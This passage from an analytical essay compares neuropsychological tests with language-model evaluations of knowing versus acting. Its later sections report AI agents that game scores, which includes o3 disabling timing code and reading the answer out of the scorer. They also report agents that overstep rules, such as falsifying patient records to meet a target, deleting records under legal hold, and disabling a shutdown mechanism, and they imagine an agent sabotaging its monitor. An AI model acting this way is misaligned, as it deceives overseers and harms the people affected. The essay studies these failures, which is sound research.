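| Kind of error | Clearest example | Change | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to bring together facts scattered through the history | JEV, ordered rules | Add a summary of the relevant facts | 79.1 → 97.4% |
| Acting on a true but irrelevant fact | Cloudflare's Clef, ordered rules | Remove the irrelevant facts | Up 33 points, to 92.4% |
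| Failing to choose the next sub-goal | JEV, household tasks | State the next sub-goal | 71.6 → 87.9% |
| Choosing the right kind of action for the wrong object | Google's Gemma 4, household tasks | Add the facts and the sub-goal | 77.5 → 86.2%, with most remaining errors of this kind |

In the household tasks, a sub-goal is an intermediate step such as fetching an object or taking it to an appliance. Giving JEV the next sub-goal raised its score by 16.3 percentage points, while giving it the facts needed for the decision raised its score by only 5.3. The written list that helped Luria and Tsvetkova's shop director may have worked similarly, by giving him the next step.

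A sub-goal also reveals part of the answer, so this improvement does not show that JEV already knew what to do. When asked for the next sub-goal, it was right only 66.8 per cent of the time. In 41 per cent of its 183 errors, it had the facts right but the sub-goal wrong, so it lacked part of the knowledge it needed. In another 37 per cent, it answered both questions correctly when asked separately but still chose the wrong action, which makes these errors better candidates for a knowledge-action dissociation.

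In the customer-service tasks, the researchers changed one field in a record so that the company's policy required a different action. JEV, Clef, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the changed records correctly, but they switched to the new action in only 22 to 57 per cent of matched cases. Eikos-27B switched in 72 per cent.

### Naming the right tools and using them

Agents also have to judge whether they need tools. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that required tools such as a source of live data, tasks that a model could do unaided, and mixtures of the two. It measured knowledge by having the model list the tools a task required without doing the task, and action by recording which tools the model used when it did the task.

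Each result falls into one of four cells. The table compares two versions of Qwen3-235B, an "instruct" version and one that reasons in writing before it acts, on tasks that required tools.

| | Instruct version (%) | Reasoning version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right tools named, right tools used | 53.23 | 92.16 |
| Right tools named, wrong tools or none used | 43.87 | 4.31 |
| Wrong tools named, right tools used | 1.29 | 2.35 |
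| Wrong on both | 1.61 | 1.18 |

The directional gap is the share of tasks where only the model's knowledge was right minus the share where only its action was right. It was 42.58 percentage points for the instruct version and 1.96 for the reasoning version, an unusually large fall. The gap fell from 10.00 to 3.87 between the corresponding versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before acting, had a gap of 44.51.

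A small directional gap can also be misleading, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On the mixed tasks, GPT-4o had a gap of zero, but it was wrong on both measures 89.40 per cent of the time.

The benefit did not extend to tasks that needed no tools. The instruct version of Qwen3-235B correctly said that it needed none in 8 per cent of these tasks, but used one anyway in about a fifth of those cases. The reasoning version correctly said so in 25 per cent of the tasks, but used a tool in about four-fifths of those cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a smaller change in the same direction, from 79 to 94 per cent. Reasoning before acting seems to help these models use tools they judge necessary more than it helps them refrain when they judge that no tool is needed.

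Part of the benefit may come from writing the judgement down, because it then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its action. This would explain why adding one sentence could redirect the agent in the grid when changing its activations could not. JEV improved in a similar way on the ordered rules, from 79.1 to 96.8 per cent, when the researchers added its own factual answers to the prompt.

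But writing out a correct judgement does not always lead a model to act on it. The Gemma 2 model in the bandit test wrote out correct calculations and still chose greedily. Reasoning can also start from a mistake. GPT-6.1 made 86 errors on the ordered rules, and it had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of them. Adding its own answers to the prompt hardly helped, because they repeated its misreadings.

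### Does a language model have a split brain?

Zhang uses the term "computational split-brain syndrome" for a model's failure to carry out a procedure it can explain. On this account, learning to predict the next word gives a model separate pathways for describing a procedure and for executing it, and nothing reliably connects them. Zhang also argues that making models larger will not solve the problem, because their components can only approximate exact operations such as subtraction.

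A split brain results from surgery that cuts the main bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres. An examiner can then show one hemisphere a picture that the other, which usually controls speech, cannot report. Language models have had no such connection cut, and a model's explanation and answer can both draw on the same text. Zhang compares the models to patients who can describe actions they cannot perform, which sounds more like the woman in Moscow than a split-brain patient.

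The evidence for separate pathways comes partly from t-SNE, a method that flattens data with many dimensions into a map. Zhang acknowledges that such maps may miss relevant structure. Even if descriptions and calculations occupy different regions, one could still influence the other. The analysis excludes models that use tools or write out their reasoning, and Zhang accepts that intermediate steps can help, as when a model works out 23 × 17 by adding 230 and 161.

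JEV chose much better when it was given its own correct answers, which should not happen if knowing and acting were disconnected. Gemma 4 chose correctly on 99.1 per cent of the ordered-rule situations with no help. These results count against a general split between knowing and acting, but they don't refute Zhang's claims about exact calculation, because the tasks involved applying rules, not arithmetic. The term "split brain" adds little to the plain statement that a model can explain some procedures it does not carry out reliably, and it wrongly suggests that researchers have found a severed connection.

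## Whether the neuropsychological methods transfer to language models

Researchers studying language models have borrowed methods from neuropsychology, not only the name "split brain." Some give models clinical tests such as card sorting. Others use its experimental designs, such as comparing what a model does with how it answers a matched question. A few infer from a gap between two scores that a model has separate parts, as neuropsychologists do with patients. The designs transfer well, and in some ways they work better with models than with people. The tests transfer only partly, and the inference transfers least well.

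### Card sorting with opposite results

Two papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about how well language models do on the Wisconsin test. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, tested three models that read both pictures and text. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed five categories in all ten runs under the most favourable condition, while 30 healthy people averaged 4.7. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave a text version to six other models, which sorted only 27 to 44 per cent of the cards correctly. Guessing would get about 25 per cent right, and people usually get 70 to 80 per cent.

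Most of the disagreement comes from whether the models could reason in writing before they answered. Hao and colleagues ran the test with and without written reasoning, and either showed the cards as pictures or described them in words. The table gives the average number of categories completed in 64 cards.

| Model | Pictures, answer only | Text, answer only | Pictures, written reasoning | Text, written reasoning |
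|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

The six models in the other paper received the task as text and could reply only with an answer. Under those conditions, the models that Hao and colleagues called flexible completed fewer than one category on average. So the two papers largely agree about how models perform when they must answer immediately.

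They disagree about whether a fair test lets the model reason at length. De Langis and colleagues argue that it should not, because psychologists demand quick responses in such tests to prevent deliberate thought. That argument fits some of their other tasks, but the clinical card sort has no time limit, and some of Teuber's patients talked their way through it. Written reasoning still differs from human thought, because a model may be able to reread its earlier guesses about the rule, while a patient has to remember his.

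The papers also scored the test differently. Hao and colleagues counted runs of ten correct cards, which is a strict measure. A model that has an 80 per cent chance of sorting each card correctly, independently of the others, has an 11 per cent chance of getting any given ten cards all right. It could therefore sort most cards correctly and still complete few categories.

The wording of the instructions also affected the scores. Hao and colleagues told their models that the rule would involve only colour, shape or number, and never a combination. When they left out the part about combinations, Gemini's average fell from 4.8 categories to 2.6, and Claude's from 5.0 to 4.7. The other team averaged its results over 30 versions of the prompt, which is a better way to avoid depending on one wording. But it also told the models that the rule would change, and this kind of warning hid the deficit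 in the wounded men whom Teuber's group first tested.

A model may have had a similar warning from its training data, since decades of articles describe the Wisconsin test. It can't have memorized the answers, because the cards and rules came in random order. But if it recognized the test, it could predict that the rule would change after a run of correct answers. To check, Hao and colleagues disguised the test as a classification of alien planets by orbit, atmosphere and number of moons, and the models did about as well as before. This is good evidence that they did not depend on the familiar cards, but they may still have recognized the test's structure, which was the same. To find out, researchers could keep the rule the same throughout and see whether a model abandons it anyway.

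### Similar scores for different reasons

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave card sorting and two other tests to ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each sorting rule, a player's score was five divided by the number of cards needed to get five right in a row, or zero if the player never did. A player who makes one error after the rule changes and then sorts five cards correctly scores 5/6, or 0.83. Eleven people averaged 0.78. The best models matched or beat the people when the cards were described in words, but models generally did worse with pictures.

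The models resembled people less in their errors than in their scores. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of the tests people and models found hard. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had trouble with roughly the same versions as people did. For the other eight models, the correlation between model difficulty and human difficulty was near zero or negative.

Another test required players to search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes unnecessarily. People made few errors, and almost none when they had a record of their earlier moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had that record, and several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to use information they already have. However, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it also received the same information in words, so it may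 have misread the picture. Either way, the test measured something different in models than in people.

A model can also predict people's choices well without being able to make similar choices itself. Centaur is a language model trained on human choices from 160 experiments. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had it do tasks by itself, so that each choice depended on its own earlier choices. In a task where the better of two options changed halfway through, Centaur never switched in some runs. In card sorting, which it had not trained on, it made far more perseverative errors than people did.

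Namazova and colleagues explain how good prediction can hide this. Suppose a person chooses the left option 50 times and then the right option 50 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only once, but if it made the choices itself, it would choose left forever. For the same reason, anyone testing whether a model perseverates has to let it build up its own history of choices.

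Perseverative errors in card sorting have at least a modest statistical link with frontal damage, which researchers established by testing hundreds of patients whose injuries they had located. Nobody has done anything comparable for models, so a model's score describes how well it discovers and changes rules under particular conditions but is not a diagnosis. A wrong sort also does not show a knowledge-action dissociation, because the examiner withholds the rule in force and the model may not know it. The written reasoning could help here, since Hao and colleagues had the models state their current guess about the rule before placing each card. One could compare each guess with the placement, much as Teuber compared his patients' remarks with what they did.

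### Copying an agent at the moment of choice

Questions can change what a model does next, as they did for some people in the letter-monitoring task. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) warn in *Alignment Revisited* that when a model answers a question about a principle and then faces a related choice in the same session, it tends to make the choice fit its earlier answer. Kruthof avoided this problem by asking for the rules in a copy of the conversation (a forked transcript), a method that can test much more than recall.

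Suppose an agent is clearing old files from a company's server. Its instructions forbid it to delete files under a legal hold, even if the files have expired. It finds an expired file under a hold when the disk is nearly full. A researcher saves the conversation and the state of the server, then makes 300 copies and divides them into three groups. The results below are invented.

| What happens in each group of 100 copies | Correct (%) |
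|---|---|
| Plain recall: "What do your instructions say about legal holds?" | 98 |
| Matched question: "This file has expired and is under a legal hold, and the disk is nearly full. Do your instructions let you delete it?" | 70 |
| Action: the agent carries on with its work | 66 |

The gap between plain recall and action is 32 points, but the matched question reduces it to four, as happened with the three-year-olds once the question mentioned blue trucks. The agent errs about as often when it only has to judge this file as when it has to deal with it, so most of the trouble is in applying the rule to a conflicting case. If the researcher had measured only plain recall and action, they might have concluded that the agent knows the rule but can't control its behaviour.

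The remaining four-point difference could be due to chance, because with 100 copies in each group its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −9 to +17 points. With 2,000 copies in each group, the interval would run from about 1 to 7 points, which excludes zero. A patient asked to make the same decision 2,000 times would remember previous attempts.

But testing 2,000 copies of one model is more like giving one patient the same item 2,000 times than like testing 2,000 subjects, and the results don't show how the model would handle other files, rules or wordings. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out and leave a small average difference, as they did in GPT-4o's gap of zero on tool use. The researcher would have to repeat the comparison over many decisions to find out whether the agent judges wrongly and acts wrongly on the same ones.

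A useful addition would be a group of copies that write down the next command without running it. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Yu, Carroll and Bentley in which models under the same policy had a violation rate of zero when they could only write text and up to 85 per cent when they had working tools. If this result holds generally, even a well-matched written question may make an agent look more obedient than it is.

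Researchers can also edit the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an automated system that investigates why a model did something and tests its explanations this way. The explanations come from a language model and may be partly wrong, so the evaluation relies only on the measured effect of each edit, a sensible precaution with any model's account of its own behaviour.

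Finally, researchers can change a model's internal activity during a run without changing the model itself. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, explain that the obvious method, setting part of the activity to zero, can mislead. That part may almost never be zero in normal use, so the model may fail because the change disrupted all the processing that follows. Swelling around a tumour causes a similar problem in patients.

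A safer method, activation patching, replaces the activity of one part of the model with the activity that part shows for a different input. In the server example, the replacement could come from a run in which the file was not under a hold. If the agent then deletes the file, that part probably carries information about the hold that affects the decision.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what they choose. Several groups have looked for a gap between the two in language models. Such a gap is not quite a knowledge-action dissociation, because a preference has no right answer, but this research shows how much the size of a gap can depend on how researchers ask.

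Gu and colleagues first asked models about a general principle, such as whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. They then gave them a specific choice, such as whether to continue a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he". Their simplest measure is the difference between two proportions:

D = |share of specific choices that fit the principle − share of general answers that endorse it|

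If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings and follows it in five of ten choices, D is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. D averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Those averages include some poorly matched pairs. One pair first asked whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, then had the model play Peter and choose between Veronica and Flora. A model could answer that most people care more about looks and still have Peter choose the richer woman without being inconsistent.

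In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested the method more directly by changing which answers were available. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. They also inferred a ranking of the same values from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's two rankings were identical.

When models had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the values Llama 3.1 405B expressed in abstract comparisons and its choices in dilemmas was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons and the researchers left those answers out. Forcing a choice had apparently made the model express preferences it hardly had, and those did not predict its choices in the dilemmas. When models could decline to choose in the dilemmas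 as well, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Too few definite choices remained to produce a reliable ranking, so this drop does not mean that the models' choices had again stopped matching their values.

So the same model's gap can look large or fairly small, depending on whether the model is allowed to answer "depends". Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its prompt before it faced the dilemmas. Such a reminder is of limited use if the ranking doesn't settle the dilemma, and it did not reliably help. In the Claude models, it lowered the correlation.

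### Does a gap reveal separate systems?

Neuropsychologists can infer separate systems from patients' scores only if they have healthy people for comparison, the damage is localized, the brains were organized alike before the injury, and the patients were trying to do what the examiner asked. All of these conditions are hard to meet with language models.

It is hard to say what a healthy language model would be. Twenty models from different companies differ in size, training and purpose, so they are not a sample from one population in the way that 20 healthy volunteers roughly are. Testing people can show how well a task can be done, but not how large a gap between knowing a rule and acting on it is normal for a model. The best control is usually the same model in another condition, such as before part of its training or without pressure from the user. That comparison can show what widened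 the gap without requiring the researcher to decide what is normal.

The premise about damage fails more seriously. Training created the gaps in models, and unlike a lesion, it can improve one ability while harming another. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model trained to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Its compliance rose from 4 to 90 per cent, but its score on third-person questions testing knowledge of the constraints fell from 93 to 36 per cent. When asked to list its own constraints, it named an average of 0.16 out of five, compared with 0.48 for the untrained version.

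If two patients had differed in this way, the crossover in their scores would have been evidence of partly separate components, because neuropsychologists assume that injury never improves performance. But here a single round of training raised one score and lowered the other. The trained model also reported its behaviour better when the researchers did not ask for a list, so part of the apparent loss came from how the question was asked.

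Researchers can look inside a model for separate mechanisms instead of inferring them from test scores. Hanna and colleagues did this for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five concerned its use, such as reasoning or recalling facts. For each task, they searched for the circuit, which is the smallest set of connected parts that can still do the task when researchers disrupt the rest of the model.

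Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for form and use overlapped very little, but so did circuits for different tasks about form, so the low overlap alone doesn't seem to support two systems. They found more support when they tested whether the circuit for one task could do another. Circuits for form did better on other tasks about form than on tasks about use, and circuits for use did better on other tasks about use than on tasks about form.

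Researchers looking for separate circuits for stating a rule and following it will face the same problem. Little overlap between the two circuits would be evidence of separation only if the circuits for two ways of stating the same rule overlapped much more. Because overlap and shared ability led to different conclusions about language, researchers should also decide beforehand which of the two they will use to judge separation.

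The premise of shared organization holds perfectly for copies of one model, but only approximately for people. It is much weaker across different models, and nothing so far supports extending it from people to models. Hao and colleagues suggest that it does extend, because their models made more errors, similar to those of patients, when told to play someone with impaired self-control or another frontal problem. Claude's score, for example, fell from five categories to 1.5. But a model can act out what it has read about patients without being organized like a brain, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the performances may reflect stereotypes.

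### Models that acknowledge a rule and break it for a score

The woman in Moscow had nothing to gain by tapping once. But developers train many agents with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If breaking a rule raised the score in training, the model may have learned to break it, in which case its behaviour is not a failure of control.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the best-known evidence of this dissociation in a language model. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 to write fast code and compared the code's results with a correct answer. In one run, o3 wrote code that disabled the step needed to measure its speed, then searched the scoring program for the correct answer and returned it. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted what the user wanted, and it answered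 "no" each time.

Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. On another task, METR tried four additions to the prompt, with 20 attempts for each. Even when the prompt said the work would help scientists, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 attempts. People who took METR's tasks were paid for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

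o3 usually did not cheat. METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs on a large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set, where models could see how the scoring worked. On some tasks, o3 consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted. Those cases look more like a misunderstanding, so the ten answers of "no" apply only to that plan.

More recent models have shown similar behaviour in simulated jobs. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios with a performance target that was hard to reach honestly. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. It called the other 25 patients' test results "data entry errors" and overwrote them so that the patients would qualify.

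A panel of other models classified 62.8 per cent of Grok 4.20's runs as containing serious violations, compared with 21.2 per cent of GPT-5.5's and none of Claude Opus 4.7's. Conflicting orders cannot fully explain the violations, because Gemini 3.1 Pro violated constraints in 42.5 per cent of runs when the user demanded the result and in 45.0 per cent when the user only mentioned it would be desirable.

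The models often judged their own runs unethical afterwards. This is weaker evidence of a knowing violation than it seems, because by then they had the full run in context. A better test would fork the transcript just before the agent changes the records and ask the model there whether the change would be unethical.

Neither experiment shows that reinforcement learning caused the violations, since neither varied the training. *RLVP* (2026) reports an experiment that did. Agents rewarded only for finishing small tasks learned to finish them, but in nearly every episode they broke rules that did not affect the reward, such as a requirement to check a condition before acting. When the researchers also penalized violations, these almost disappeared, and the agents still usually succeeded. This shows that agents can learn to break a rule when their rewards do not depend on following it. It does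 not show that they broke the rules knowingly, because they were not asked whether they knew them.

### Telling failed control from another goal

A correct answer to a matched question does not show whether an agent lost control or was pursuing something else. Teuber's patients would have answered correctly, and o3 did. To find out, researchers have to change the circumstances and see which changes affect the agent's behavior.

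| Change | If control failed | If the model was pursuing another goal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the rule just before the choice | Violations should fall, at least briefly | Little should change |
| Remove the benefit of breaking the rule | Little should change | Violations should fall |
| Make the wrong response less habitual | Violations should fall | Little should change |
| Block the usual way of breaking the rule | Violations should stop | The model should look for another way |

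On these criteria, o3's cheating looks much more like the pursuit of a high score. Reminders hardly reduced it, and it took several coordinated steps, including code that restored normal timing whenever the scoring program was not running. A mere failure to suppress a habit would not easily explain those steps.

The bullet points in Gamage's long conversations are closer to failed control. Gamage chose arbitrary style rules unrelated to safety training, and a model gained nothing obvious by breaking them. But developers may have instilled the habit by rewarding neatly formatted summaries in training. A learned habit can persist after the reward has gone, so one has to remove any current benefit of breaking a rule to tell habit from reward-seeking.

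Lee and colleagues came close to this test by varying the pressure to finish while keeping the rule the same. They gave agents three jobs that could not be finished without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to get a database below a size limit, which it could do only by deleting records under a legal hold. The agents could always stop and report the problem. Across four models, violations rose from 29.2 to 58.3 per cent when the prompt told agents to finish the job and the system kept urging them to continue.

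This is consistent with an agent that puts finishing the task ahead of following the rule. However, the added pressure was itself an instruction, so the agents may have been trying to obey the user and misjudged which instruction took priority. It is also unclear how often the agents knew they were breaking the rule, because Lee and colleagues scored what the agents did, not whether they could state the rule.

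In the three models that Lee and colleagues analysed together, what the simulated user said also affected how often agents broke the rule. Agents broke it in 65.3 per cent of runs when the user said "I trust you", and in 41.7 per cent when the user kept asking "are you confident in what you just did? Why?" The question didn't mention the rule, but it may have worked as a reminder. The agents may instead have behaved better because someone seemed to be checking.

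Another result slightly favours the first explanation. With no user present, asking agents to keep notes on the basis for each decision reduced violations from 51.4 to 35.4 per cent, although an agent might still expect someone to read the notes. The notes made no difference in one model, gpt-oss-20b.

An agent may also break a rule because it is confused about its situation. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a coding agent that puts a bug in the program that monitors it. The agent may be scheming or may have made a mistake, and the two problems need different remedies. A related paper, *Model Incrimination*, describes six settings in which researchers can practise listing possible explanations and testing them.

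Such tests have already overturned some alarming interpretations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems. They appeared to be protecting themselves, but a closer look pointed to confusion. The paper also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated a test as a puzzle calling for unconventional solutions, or as a simulation without consequences. A model that thinks it is playing a game may state the rule correctly and break it deliberately without thinking the user would mind.

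One METR task allowed only a small set of programming operations, and models often used forbidden ones, which tended to produce high scores. METR left this task out of its count because it could not tell whether the models had learned to do this for the score or had forgotten the restriction. A researcher could copy the transcript just before a forbidden operation and ask the model whether the rules allow it. If the model answers yes, it has forgotten or misunderstood the restriction. If it answers no, the researcher could rerun the task with scoring that gives no credit for forbidden operations, tell the model about the change, and see whether it still uses them.
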